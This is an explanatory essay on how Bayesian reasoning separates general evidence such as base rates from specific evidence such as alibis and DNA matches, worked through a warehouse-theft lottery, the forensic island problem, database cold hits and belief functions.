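# Specific and General Evidence in Probabilistic Reasoning

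## How does an alibi differ from a report of how people were chosen?

Specific evidence bears on one particular case and not equally on every case of its kind. For example, a witness may say that a suspect was across town at the time of a theft. General evidence concerns how common a feature is among cases of a kind, or how cases come to have it, such as the rate of a disease in a population or the rules an organiser used to pick people for a job. Nearly every judgement about a single uncertain case draws on both, and probability theory has a rule for combining them.

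Psychologists and lawyers took up the contrast for different reasons. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, distinguished "prior or background information" from "specific evidence concerning the individual case" and asked whether people give each the right weight. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, described the same contrast more plainly, as one between information about how things usually are and information about how they appear to be this time. Lawyers had a practical interest. In 1970, Finkelstein and Fairley gave one of the first systematic accounts of how probability theory could help a court weigh evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). By the end of the decade, critics had invented cases in which the evidence makes a defendant very probably guilty but a verdict against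 him still seems wrong. Those cases involve bare statistical evidence, meaning a base rate offered as the main or only ground for a conclusion about one member of a group.

The difference between the two sorts of evidence is harder to state than these examples suggest. One small case with all its numbers given will help.

### The warehouse

A warehouse employs 100 workers, including Alex. The foreman plans a theft from it and chooses his crew by putting all 100 names in a box and drawing 30. After the theft, investigators learn about the draw from someone who watched it but cannot remember any of the names drawn. How probable is it that Alex took part?

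Without other evidence, the probability that Alex took part is 0.30. The proportion of a population that has some feature is the base rate of that feature, and the base rate of taking part is 30 in 100. Because the foreman drew by lot, every worker was equally likely to be chosen, so the base rate applies to each of them. This is Alex's prior probability, the probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence is taken into account. The word "prior" is a little misleading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because it suggests an order in time. Investigators might learn of the lottery weeks after interviewing Alex, and it would still supply the prior for assessing what he told them.

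Most writers who apply probability to trials use it to measure how confident someone with the given evidence ought to be. This lets them give a probability to a past event, even though the selection is over and Alex either took part or did not. On this reading, 0.30 can be the right figure for the investigators but the wrong one for the foreman, because he read the names.

Now Alex produces an alibi. An alibi is a statement of where the accused person was, and *Children as Alibi Corroborators for Adults* notes that the support for it usually comes from another person, and more rarely from a receipt or a video recording. Alex's support comes from a friend with no connection to the warehouse, who tells investigators that the two of them spent the night at the friend's flat. The friend could be lying or could have the wrong night. The investigators have therefore learned only that Alex can produce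 an alibi of this quality, and they need to ask how likely that was under each hypothesis.

Suppose the probability of the alibi is 0.05 if Alex took part, since he would need a friend who was willing to lie or honestly mistaken, and only 0.5 if he did not, since many innocent people spend the night alone and can name nobody. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that Alex took part, so the ratio is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. A ratio below one makes the hypothesis less probable, a ratio above one makes it more probable, and a ratio of exactly one leaves its probability unchanged.

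Both probabilities in the ratio matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Triggs and Buckleton in which a prosecutor points out that a child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do so. That figure alone doesn't show that the rocking is evidence of abuse, however damning it sounds. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is one and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

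To combine the alibi with the lottery it is easiest to work in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30 / 0.70, which is 3/7 or about 0.43. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very simple form. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

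$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}$$

The new odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. For Alex, that is 0.1 × 3/7, or about 0.043. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability that Alex took part has fallen from 30% to 0.043 / 1.043, or about 4%.

Counting workers gives the same result without the formula. Of the 30 who took part, we would expect 5%, or 1.5, to produce an alibi like this one. Of the 70 who did not, we would expect half, or 35, to produce one. Thieves therefore make up 1.5 of the 36.5 workers with such an alibi, or about 4%.

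The alibi barely changes the probability that each of Alex's 99 colleagues took part. Because thirty people took part and Alex now looks unlikely to be one of them, each colleague's probability rises from 0.30 to about 0.303. The rise is the same for all 99, and nobody would call it evidence against any one of them.

### A corrected count

Suppose the person who watched the draw now remembers that the foreman drew 60 names, not 30. The probability of being a thief rises from 0.30 to 0.60 for every worker about whom the investigators know nothing further. Alex's probability rises too. His prior odds are now 60/40, or 1.5, and the alibi reduces them to 0.15, which is a probability of about 13%. He is about three times as likely to be a thief as he was before the correction, but still far less likely than a worker about whom nothing further is known.

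The correction multiplied the odds for Alex and for his colleagues by the same factor, although his probability rose by nine percentage points and theirs by 30. The table adds a third worker, Dana, whom a guard thinks he saw at the loading bay during the theft. The guard's statement has a likelihood ratio of 8. Each row includes only the evidence listed in it.

| Worker | Probability if 30 took part | Probability if 60 took part | Change in the odds |
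|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with no further evidence | 30% | 60% | × 3.5 |
| Alex, with his alibi | 4% | 13% | × 3.5 |
| Dana, with the guard's statement | 77% | 92% | × 3.5 |

The likelihood ratio cancels when one set of odds is divided by the other, so every entry in the last column must be the same. Kahneman and Tversky built an experiment on this fact. They gave people short personality sketches, telling some that the sketches came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Nobody could say what the likelihood ratio of a given sketch was, but the experimenters could still check people's answers, because raising the number of engineers from 30 to 70 should multiply the odds that the person was an engineer by 5.44 for every sketch.

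The warehouse example suggests a working distinction between the two kinds of evidence. General evidence, such as the report of the lottery, sets the starting point and multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor. Specific evidence, such as Alex's alibi, multiplies one member's odds by a factor that does not apply to the others. Neither cancels the other. The alibi keeps Alex's probability well below his colleagues' whichever count is right, but how low it ends up still depends on the count.

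This reasoning makes two assumptions. The first is that the foreman drew by lot from all 100 workers. If he had drawn only from the night shift, a report of the draw would have raised the probability of guilt for those workers and cleared the others, and the investigators would have had to decide which group's base rate to use for Alex (the problem of choosing a reference class). The second is that the corrected count doesn't affect how reliable the alibi is. That is reasonable if the witness is an outsider, but less so if the witness also worked at the warehouse, because with 60 thieves among 100 workers, the witness is more likely to have been involved in the theft and to have a reason to lie.

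### Where the alibi's numbers come from

Specific evidence, like general evidence, relies on statistics. The alibi's figures of 0.05 and 0.5 are claims about how often people of a certain sort can produce an alibi of a certain sort. Without some such generalization, nobody could assess the weight of the friend's statement. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) defend a sharp line between evidence about a particular crime and evidence about a type of person, but they fully accept that all evidence relies on generalizations, and that even a DNA match picks out a person only by traits that others could share. On the working account, the alibi is specific because Alex has one and his colleagues, so far as anybody knows, do not.

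Researchers have tried to estimate the second of these figures. *The illusion of the perfect alibi* describes a study in which experimenters falsely accused 841 laypeople of a mock robbery and asked each for a true alibi for one of 16 periods on a Tuesday or a Saturday. The experimenters wanted to establish a base rate of alibis among innocent people, because investigators often treat having an alibi as a clear sign of innocence and lacking one as a clear sign of guilt.

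Evidence from real cases suggests a figure well below one. In *But I Wasn't There!*, Heath, Stein and Afiouni examined the records of 377 people whom DNA evidence had cleared after a wrongful conviction. About 65% had offered an alibi, and only about 10% had presented physical evidence in support. But innocent people with strong alibis are seldom convicted, so these records probably understate how well innocent people in general can account for their whereabouts.

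The same two figures also determine how strongly a missing alibi counts as evidence. Alex would be unable to name anybody with probability 0.95 if he took part and 0.5 if he did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.9, and with 30 thieves, lacking an alibi would raise his probability from 30% to about 45%, which is still far from proof. If alibis were much rarer, with probabilities of 0.01 for thieves and 0.1 for everyone else, having one would count as much as before, since the ratio is still 0.1, but lacking one would raise Alex's probability only from 30% to 32%.

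### Leaving one of them out

The probability that Alex took part depends on how many names the foreman drew as well as on the alibi. If the foreman had drawn 99 of the 100 names, Alex would be about 91% likely to have taken part even with his alibi, because so few workers would be innocent that a false alibi would be the more likely explanation. If the foreman had drawn only one name, the figure would be about 0.1%. An investigator who forgets the lottery and starts from even odds will arrive at about 9% however many names were drawn. Bar-Hillel and others call this failure to consider a relevant base rate the base-rate fallacy.

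A related mistake is to treat the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Someone who hears that a thief would have only a 5% chance of producing such an alibi may conclude that Alex, who has produced one, has a 5% chance of being a thief. With 30 names, that answer happens to be close to the correct 4%, which makes the mistake hard to notice. With 60 names, it is off by a factor of more than two.

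The investigator who remembers only the lottery does no better. He gives Alex the same probability as workers without an alibi, which is 30%, or 60% after the correction. If 30 workers took part, only about one in 24 of those with an alibi like Alex's is a thief, so his estimate for them is far too high.

Lawyers can make both mistakes with a single piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. A prosecutor who inverts this conditional probability concludes that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. The defence replies that about 500 of the town's 10,000 people would match, so the match is worthless because it leaves only a one in 500 chance that the defendant is the source. But the match has raised that probability twentyfold, from one in 10,000.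 If the police had already narrowed the pool to 100 suspects, the same match would make the defendant about 17% likely to be the source. The prosecutor ignores the size of the pool, which sets the initial probability, and the defence ignores how much the match raises it.

*Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008) describes the English trial of Denis Adams for rape. A DNA match implicated him, but the victim's description fitted him poorly, she failed to pick him out at an identity parade, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi that nobody challenged. The defence encouraged the jurors to assign numbers to all the evidence. The prior odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt, and the chance of a coincidental DNA match was, on the defence's figure, 1 in 20 million. The victim's evidence had a probability of 0.1 if Adams was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent. The alibi had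 a probability of 0.25 if he was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of one half.

If a match was certain given guilt, those numbers give odds of about 5.6 to 1 for guilt, or a probability of 85%. Without the alibi, the probability is 92%. The alibi therefore changed the odds, as specific evidence does, but it was about a fifth as strong as Alex's and had little effect against a DNA match. The jury convicted. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, calling Bayes' theorem "not appropriate for use in jury trials". After a second jury also convicted, the court dismissed the second appeal and condemned the method again. The judges objected to giving jurors a formula that they would probably misunderstand. Their objection does not affect whether the arithmetic is correct or which evidence belongs in which part of it.

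That question looks easy in the warehouse case because the case involves only a fair lottery and a personal alibi. Two kinds of harder case test the working account. First, some facts about a person seem to matter only through facts about a group. An earlier conviction for burglary belongs to one man alone, but, as Di Bello and colleagues discuss, the usual argument for counting it against him in a later burglary relies on the rate at which people with such records commit burglaries. Second, a procedure that decides whom investigators examine, such as a search through every name on a list, can be the same for everyone on the list and still affect what investigators should conclude about the one person it turns up.

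## What does it tell us to learn how a suspect was found?

The foreman's lottery determined who became a thief, so a report of it gives each worker a starting probability of guilt. A report of a police search cannot do this, because the search begins after the theft and determines only whom the police examine. However, the search method can affect how strong the resulting evidence is, since a match that was bound to turn up under one method may be unlikely under another.

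Statisticians study this question with the island problem, a small puzzle that keeps only the arithmetic of identifying a suspect. Slooten and Meester (2017), in *Forensic identification*, trace interest in it to *People v. Collins*, a 1960s California case against a couple who matched eyewitness descriptions. The prosecution estimated that only one couple in twelve million would match, and the jury convicted. The conviction was later overturned, largely because of flaws in the statistical reasoning.

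### One islander, picked at random

An island has 101 inhabitants, one of whom has committed a crime. The culprit left a trace that reveals some trait, such as a DNA profile. Each of the other 100 inhabitants has that trait with probability 0.01, independently of the rest. The police pick one islander, Tom, at random, test him, and find that he has the trait. What is the probability that Tom is the culprit?

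Nothing else distinguishes the islanders, so Tom starts with a probability of 1/101, or odds of 1 to 100. He certainly has the trait if he is the culprit, and has it with probability 0.01 if he is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, which brings the odds to exactly even and the probability to 50%. With N other islanders and a trait of frequency p, the same steps give

$$P(\text{Tom is the culprit})=\frac{1}{1+Np}$$

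The denominator is the number of people we should expect, before any testing, to have the trait. The culprit has it, and on average 100 × 0.01 = 1 other person does too.

Tom's result also affects the estimate of how many people have the trait. Before the test, the probability that only the culprit has it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A randomly chosen person is more likely to have the trait if many people have it, so Tom's positive result lowers this probability to about 18% and raises the expected number of people with the trait from 2 to about 2.5.

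Suppose the frequency of 1% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Finding that the culprit has the trait then suggests that it is more common than estimated. Slooten and Meester show that p in the formula should become p + σ²/p, where σ is the standard deviation. This doubles the figure from 1% to 2% and lowers the probability that Tom is the culprit from 50% to 33%, so an expert who ignores the uncertainty overstates the case against him.

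### Searching until somebody matches

Now suppose the police test the islanders one by one in random order and stop at the first person with the trait. They tell us that this person is Tom, but not how many people they tested before him.

The culprit is equally likely to stand at any of the 101 places in the order. If he stands first, the search stops at him. If he has j people ahead of him, the search reaches him only if all j lack the trait, which has probability 0.99^j. The probability that the search ends with the culprit is the average over the 101 places:

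$$\frac{1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^{100}}{101}=\frac{1-0.99^{101}}{101\times 0.01}\approx 0.63$$

The order is random, so it makes no difference that the person's name is Tom, and his probability of guilt is about 63%.

This is higher than 50% because the two matches are different evidence about how common the trait is. The random pick could have landed on someone without the trait, so its success suggested that the trait was common. The search was bound to end in a match, because the culprit himself has the trait, so its success leaves the probability that the culprit is the only person with the trait at 37%. Tom's probability of being the culprit depends on how many people the police cleared before testing him. If they tested him first, it is the same 50% as before. If they cleared the other 100 first, he is certainly the culprit. The 63% is an average over all the possible lengths of the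 search.

Joel Yellin published this formula in 1979, in a review of a book on evidence. According to Slooten and Meester, later writers have sometimes quoted it as a wrong answer to the island problem. It is correct if the suspect was found through a search, but not if the suspect was picked at random.

A report of the search procedure is hard to classify as general or specific evidence. On its own, it concerns the whole island and leaves every islander's probability of guilt at 1/101. But suppose we already know that Tom matched, and we had assumed that the police picked him at random. Learning that they searched until they found a match then multiplies his odds of guilt by about 1.7 and lowers each other islander's probability from 0.5% to about 0.37%. The working distinction sorts evidence by whether it changes the odds of one member of a group or of everyone alike, but this report changes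 nobody's odds by itself and raises Tom's in particular once we combine it with his match.

### Databases and cold hits

Police forces often compare a trace from the crime with a database of stored profiles, and they rarely test people in random order. Suppose that the island's police hold records for 21 people, and that Tom's record matches and the other 20 do not. Those 20 are innocent. Of the 80 untested people, we should expect 0.8 to share the trait, so Tom's probability of guilt is 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%.

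In *DNA as Evidence*, Donnelly and Friedman (2000) call a prosecution a "trawl case" if the match itself made the defendant a suspect. Others call such a match a cold hit. Statisticians and lawyers have argued for decades over whether a cold hit is weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected. The first report on DNA evidence by the National Research Council, an American advisory body, opposed admitting the match that had produced the suspect. Friedman and Donnelly (1999) contrasted this position with their own analysis in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*.

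The worry is easy to understand. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) compares a cold hit to a bad card trick. Spectators are impressed when a magician produces the card somebody chose, but not when he looks through the pack for the ten of diamonds and holds it up. A large search is also more likely to produce a match by coincidence. If all 21 people in the island's database were innocent, the probability of at least one match would be about 19%, compared with 1% for a test of one innocent person.

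Yet most statisticians who use Bayes' theorem think the search does not weaken the match as evidence, and some think it strengthens the match by ruling other people out. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of hypothesis. In a 1999 paper that Slooten and Meester discuss, Anders Stockmarr assessed the hypothesis that the culprit is somewhere in the database. Others assess the hypothesis that the matching person is the culprit. The table shows the results for both hypotheses on the island, along with a third comparison, between Tom and the people outside the database.

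| Hypothesis | Odds before the search | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit is somewhere in the database | 21 to 80 | 4.8 | 1.25 |
| Tom is the culprit | 1 to 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| Tom is the culprit, rather than someone outside the database | 1 to 80 | 100 | 1.25 |

Once the search has cleared the other 20, the culprit is in the database only if he is Tom, so the final odds that the culprit is in the database must equal the final odds that Tom is guilty. The ratio of 4.8 is the usual 100 divided by the 21 people in the database. It is low because the hypothesis that the culprit is in the database started with 21 times Tom's prior probability. Combining this ratio with Tom's own starting odds of 1 to 100 would wrongly put his probability of guilt below 5%, when the correct figure is 56%.

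The card trick misleads for a related reason. Finding some match in a complete search is unsurprising, but such a search is also the best way to identify the culprit. If the police tested all 101 islanders and only Tom matched, his guilt would be certain.

Suspicion of cold hits is still partly justified, because a suspect whom the police had already identified usually has other evidence against him. If such evidence had put Tom's probability at 30%, a match with a likelihood ratio of 100 would have raised it to about 98%. After the trawl, his probability is only 56% because it started very low, even though the match is slightly stronger evidence than it would have been without the search.

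Courts have not always distinguished the strength of the match from the strength of the case. In *United States v. Davis* (2009), the defendant argued that the DNA evidence should be excluded because experts disagreed over how to express the significance of a cold hit. *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects* (Kaye, 2008) criticised judges in trawl cases for trying to avoid the statistical debate, though not for their decisions. It defended admitting the ordinary random-match probability, with no adjustment for the search. The table offers some support for reporting that figure. The ratio of 100 depends only on how rare the trait is, while the 125 also depends on how likely the culprit was to be in the database, and the 4.8 on how suspicion was spread within it. Slooten and Meester argue that legal systems generally want experts to report the strength of the evidence and leave such prior judgements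 to the court.

Expanding a database can make it more likely to contain the culprit but make a single match less reliable, and these two effects are easy to confuse. Slooten and Meester imagine a database of 100,000 people, many of them with previous convictions, that has a 20% chance of containing the culprit. The culprit's profile occurs in one in ten million people. When a search yields exactly one match, that person is the culprit 96% of the time. If the police expand the database to two million people, the chance that it contains the culprit might rise to 50%, but a single match would then be right only 83% of the time, because most of the added people are unlikely to be the culprit but can still match by coincidence.

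For a particular person, though, expanding the database can make a match stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose that suspicion falls equally on everyone in the original database, and equally, but less heavily, on everyone added later. A person from the original database who is the only match has odds of guilt of 25 to 1. If the police add the other 1.9 million people and none of them matches, his odds rise to 40 to 1, because the search has ruled out more of the other possible culprits. Someone from the added group who is the only match has odds of about 3 to 1. The 83% is a base rate for matches from the larger database, and anyone who knows which part of the database a person came from can estimate that person's chance of guilt more accurately.

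### When the choice of suspect depends on who is guilty

The calculations so far assume that the police were no more likely to test Tom if he was guilty than if he was innocent. Real investigators usually have reasons for their choices. Slooten and Meester call a search biased when the choice of suspect depends on who the culprit is, and they add a separate factor for it:

$$\text{odds of guilt}=\frac{1}{p}\times\frac{P(\text{police choose Tom}\mid\text{he is guilty})}{P(\text{police choose Tom}\mid\text{he is innocent})}\times\text{prior odds}$$

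The middle factor is a likelihood ratio that measures how strongly the police's choice to test Tom points to his guilt. Suppose instinct makes the police three times as likely to test an islander if he is the culprit. Their choice then triples Tom's odds of guilt before anyone knows his test result. A positive result brings his odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of guilt, compared with 50% if the police had picked him at random.

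A juror should not count the same evidence twice. If the police chose Tom because a witness described him, and the juror also hears the witness, their choice gives the juror no further evidence. The choice is additional evidence only when it reflects something the juror has not heard.

The police's choice can also count in a suspect's favour. In one of Slooten and Meester's examples, a man has a 40% prior probability of guilt, and three other people have 10% each. The police are 10,000 times as likely to select him if one of those three is guilty as if he is. This could happen if any of the three would steer the police towards him if guilty. His selection then lowers his probability of guilt from 40% to about one in 7,500. A match with a DNA profile whose frequency is one in ten million raises it again, to about 99.9%.

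A case with no bias can produce the same final figure. Suppose the three others are the man's brothers, and each would share his profile with probability one in 1,000, compared with one in ten million for a stranger. The match is now 5,000 times weaker as evidence, because a guilty brother could explain it, and the man's probability of guilt is again about 99.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer whether the complication is how the police behaved or how a family shares its genes, so it is hard to classify selection procedures by their effect on the odds alone.

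### From the pool to the person

Every islander has started with a probability of 1/101 only because there is no reason to suspect one person more than another. The foreman's draw justified equal starting probabilities in the warehouse, but the culprit on the island was not chosen by lot.

Kerkvliet and Meester (2018), in *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions*, think that a uniform prior is not good enough. Investigators know that someone on the island did it, which is information about a group. A uniform prior turns this into a statement about each individual, and courts try individuals. They give the example of a Dutch case in which a car with two people in it caused an accident and nobody could establish who had been driving. A fifty-fifty prior treats the question like the toss of a coin known to be fair, but nobody had comparable knowledge about the driver.

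Their alternative is a theory of belief functions that Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among individual possibilities. A belief function divides it among sets of possibilities, and the support for a set need not be split among its members. If m(C) is the support for the set C, the belief in a claim A is the total support of all the sets that lie wholly within A:

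$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{C\subseteq A} m(C)$$

On the island, we initially assign all the support to the set of 101 people. Our belief that the culprit is one of them is 1, and our belief that he is Tom is 0. When we get new information, we remove the possibilities it rules out from each set, discard any set that becomes empty, and rescale the remaining support so it adds up to 1 again.

After the random pick, we know that Tom and the culprit both have the trait, so the support goes to the set of people with the trait, whoever they are. That set contains only Tom if none of the other 100 people has the trait, which has probability 0.99^100, so the belief that Tom is guilty is about 37%. The belief that he is innocent is zero, because every set that still has support includes him. The remaining 63% supports neither claim. Ordinary probability doesn't allow such a remainder, because the probabilities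 of guilt and innocence must add up to 100%.

When the search stops at the first match, the belief in the suspect's guilt is the probability that exactly one of 101 people has the trait, given that at least one does. The same method applies to the database search, with 80 untested people instead of 100.

| How the police found Tom | Probability of guilt, with equal priors | Belief in guilt, with no individual priors |
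|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 50% | 37% |
| Search of a database, 20 others cleared | 56% | 45% |
| Search until the first match | 63% | 58% |

Critics have complained that belief functions have no betting interpretation, that Shafer's rule for combining them is arbitrary, and that a court has to reach a decision even when belief in guilt and belief in innocence are both zero. Kerkvliet and Meester reply that they give a betting interpretation elsewhere, that they do not use Shafer's rule, and that a court with no belief in guilt should not convict. The last reply seems right, because a verdict of not guilty does not require belief in innocence.

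The way the theory handles new information is more troubling. In another of their examples, the suspects are a father, a mother and a son. The evidence gives 0.9 support to the parents jointly and 0.1 to the son. If we then learn that the culprit is a man, the parents' full 0.9 passes to the father. Someone who had split the 0.9 evenly between the parents would instead give him 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Clearing the mother removes one of the two ways the evidence against the parents could have been correct, so one would expect it to weaken that evidence at least a little.

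The same thing happens on the island. With equal priors, Tom's positive test lowered the probability that nobody else had the trait from 37% to 18%. With belief functions, it stays at 37%. Belief functions therefore assign less confidence than ordinary probability to Tom's guilt, but twice as much to his being the only person with the trait. Kerkvliet and Meester could answer that the drop to 18% depends on equal priors, which they reject. They also show that anyone with good grounds for equal priors can put them into a belief function and recover the 50% exactly. The foreman's lottery would provide such grounds, but they think ignorance alone does not.

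### Is random picking the mark of bare statistics?

Other kinds of draw, besides a lottery among the suspects, can connect a group to one of its members. In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, Kyburg (2022) supposes that 90% of Swedes are Protestants and that somebody draws a man called Petersen at random from among them. We can then say that the chance that Petersen is a Protestant is 0.9. This draw determines whom we consider but doesn't affect anybody's religion. Philosophers use the term direct inference for setting one's confidence about a single case equal to a known frequency or chance. Kyburg worries that the principle gives trivial results if we apply it without restriction.

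*Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence*, a paper in the student-oriented journal Philosophy Nouveau (2026), proposes that this sort of draw distinguishes bare statistical evidence from individual evidence. The proposal is meant to clarify the common thought that individual evidence is about a person in a way that statistics are not. On this account, well-known puzzles about statistical proof look like paradoxes only because the details of the examples hide the random picking.

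The proposal fits the simplest cases well. In the Prison Yard case, prosecutors try one of 100 prisoners solely because 99 of them took part in an attack. They could have tried any of the other prisoners on exactly the same evidence.

But to meet the criterion, the random picking must explain how the evidence comes to apply to the suspect, not just how he came to the police's attention. The police picked Tom at random, yet his positive test still multiplied his odds, and nobody else's, by 100.

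The picking also does not have to be random in the ordinary sense. If a detective accuses Alex out of dislike, with no evidence except that the foreman drew 30 of the 100 names, the evidence is as bare as if he had chosen Alex by rolling dice. A defender of the account can say that a pick counts as random when it is independent of guilt, meaning that the detective was equally likely to choose Alex whether or not Alex took part. This improves the account, and it matches the condition under which the factor for a biased search equals one.

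The account doesn't cover every case. Suppose that 24 of the 30 thieves worked on the night shift, which has 40 workers, and that investigators learn this and accuse one of the 40 at random. His probability of guilt is 24/40, or 60%. The choice was not independent of guilt, since a thief was 3.5 times as likely as an innocent worker to be accused. Yet the only evidence against him is the rate for his shift. The natural reply is that the investigators picked at random within the shift. This reply lets the account handle any statistic, provided that someone first names the group from which the suspect was randomly picked.

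But a DNA match also fits this description. Kerkvliet and Meester observe that searching the island until somebody matches amounts to picking a random person from those who have the trait. If we knew that exactly two islanders had it, the whole case against Tom would be that he belongs to a group of two, one of whom is guilty, and prosecutors could make the same case against the other man. If random picking from any group makes evidence bare, then Tom's match is bare statistical evidence, and so is every match with a trait that two people could share. To avoid that result, the account needs a reason to treat the night shift as a mere group and people who share a DNA profile as something more.

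## Can probability theory itself draw the line?

Bayes' theorem appears to separate general from specific evidence. It multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and in the warehouse case the lottery report supplied the prior and the alibi supplied the ratio. If the two kinds of evidence always had these roles, general evidence would be whatever sets a prior, and specific evidence would be whatever enters through a likelihood ratio.

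But investigators can learn the evidence in a different order and reach the same result. Suppose they know only that the foreman drew either 30 names or 60, which they think equally likely, and the watcher has not yet come forward. Alex's probability is the average of 30% and 60%, which is 45%, or odds of 9 to 11. They hear the alibi first. Multiplying the odds by its ratio of 0.1 lowers them to about 0.082, a probability of 7.6%.

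Then they learn that the foreman drew 30 names. If Alex took part, the probability of a 30-name draw is only 1/3, because a draw of 60 was twice as likely to include him. If he did not take part, it is 7/11. The lottery report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 11/21, or about 0.52, and lowers the odds to 0.043, which corresponds to the familiar probability of 4%. In this order, the alibi helps to set the prior and the lottery report serves as evidence.

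With H for the hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ for the two pieces of evidence, the general rule is

$$\text{final odds}=\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not-}H,E_1)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\text{prior odds}$$

As long as the ratio for the later piece of evidence takes the earlier piece into account, multiplying the two ratios gives the probability of both pieces together if H is true, divided by their probability if H is false. That product is the same whichever piece comes first.

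"Prior" and "evidence" therefore name roles in a calculation, and the same fact can play either role. This is especially clear in the standard Bayesian picture that Meacham (2010) uses in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*. In that picture, a person's confidence at any time is the confidence she would have had before receiving any evidence, conditional on everything she has learned since. The lottery report then counts as evidence, like the alibi, rather than as a prior.

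### Knowing the rate already

The two reports still bear on Alex differently. The lottery report bears on him only because it reveals the rate at which the foreman chose workers. Once investigators know the rate is 30%, it makes no difference whether they learned it from the watcher or the foreman's diary. The alibi matters even to investigators who already know the rate.

Statisticians have a term for this relation. A screens off B from C when, once A is known, learning B no longer changes the probability of C. The best formal candidate for the distinction uses this idea. Let K be the known base rate or chance. Evidence E is general for a case if

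$$P(H\mid K,E)=P(H\mid K)$$

and specific otherwise. Irrelevant facts also satisfy the equation, so a full definition would add that general evidence must matter to somebody who does not yet know the rate.

The criterion gives the right answers in the original warehouse case. If investigators are certain that the foreman drew 30 of the 100 names by lot, Alex's probability stays at 30% whether a second watcher confirms the number or misremembers it as 60. The alibi lowers his probability to 4%.

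The criterion also seems to give the correct result if Alex has debts and a grudge against his employer. These facts concern him alone, so someone who sorted evidence by its subject might count them as specific. Ordinarily they would make him more likely to be the thief. But they had no effect on a fair draw, so anyone who knows that the draw was fair should leave the probability that he is the thief at 30%. The criterion therefore does not count them as specific evidence.

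### Three changes to the warehouse

Suppose an alibi proves that Alex's colleague Bob is innocent. This raises the probability that Alex is guilty from 30/100 to 30/99, or about 30.3%, just as Alex's alibi slightly raised the probability for each of his colleagues. The known rate did not screen off Bob's alibi from Alex's guilt, so by the criterion the alibi is specific evidence against Alex.

Even a change of a third of a percentage point matters, because such changes add up. If investigators clear 50 of Alex's colleagues, his probability of being a thief reaches 60%, and if they clear 70, he is certainly a thief. The result also depends on the foreman's method. If the foreman had decided on each worker separately, with a 30% chance each time, Bob's innocence would have left Alex's probability at exactly 30%. It seems odd that the same alibi for Bob should be specific to Alex under one method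 but not the other.

The working account from the start gives a better result here. Bob's alibi multiplies the odds for each of his 99 colleagues by the same factor, 70/69, so on that account it is specific evidence about Bob and general evidence about everyone else.

Now suppose the foreman drew 20 names from a box holding the names of the 50 night workers, and 10 from another holding the names of the 50 day workers. The overall rate is still 30%, but it is 40% for night workers and 20% for day workers. Investigators who know all this but not Alex's shift should assign a 30% probability to his name having been drawn. Learning that he works nights raises that probability to 40%, so "Alex works nights" is specific evidence relative to the overall rate. But suppose a clerk had already told them that the rate for Alex's shift was 40%, without naming the shift. Learning that he works nights would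 then leave the probability at 40%.

We can treat the alibi the same way. We would expect one of the 20 thieves on the night shift to produce an alibi like Alex's, and 15 of the 30 innocent night workers. The rate of guilt among night workers with such an alibi is therefore one in 16. Anyone who starts from that rate for Alex has already used his alibi and will learn nothing more from it. This is a problem for the criterion, because "the known rate" could refer to more than one number.

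The last change leaves the lottery as it was, but researchers announce that alibis from friends are false far more often than anyone thought, so a thief would produce one like Alex's with probability 0.25 instead of 0.05. This is general evidence by ordinary standards, since it concerns a kind of alibi and does not mention Alex. Yet it leaves his prior at 30% and changes the likelihood ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. The new odds are 0.5 × 3/7, or 3/14, so the probability that Alex is a thief rises from 4% to about 18%. For workers with no alibi, the probability falls from 45% to 39%, because lacking an alibi is now weaker evidence of theft.

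Whether this news is general under the criterion depends on what else the investigators know. If they know only the 30% rate, the news does not change Alex's probability. If they also know about his alibi, it more than quadruples that probability. Similarly, the report of a police search on the island had no effect until somebody combined it with Tom's match.

| New evidence | What investigators already know | Alex before | Alex after | Verdict |
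|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's alibi | 30 of 100 took part | 30% | 4% | Specific |
| Bob is innocent | Exactly 30 of 100 took part | 30% | 30.3% | Specific |
| Alex works nights | The rates for both shifts | 30% | 40% | Specific |
| Alex works nights | The rate for Alex's own shift | 40% | 40% | General |
| Such alibis are often false | 30 of 100 took part | 30% | 30% | General |
| Such alibis are often false | The same, and Alex's alibi | 4% | 18% | Specific |

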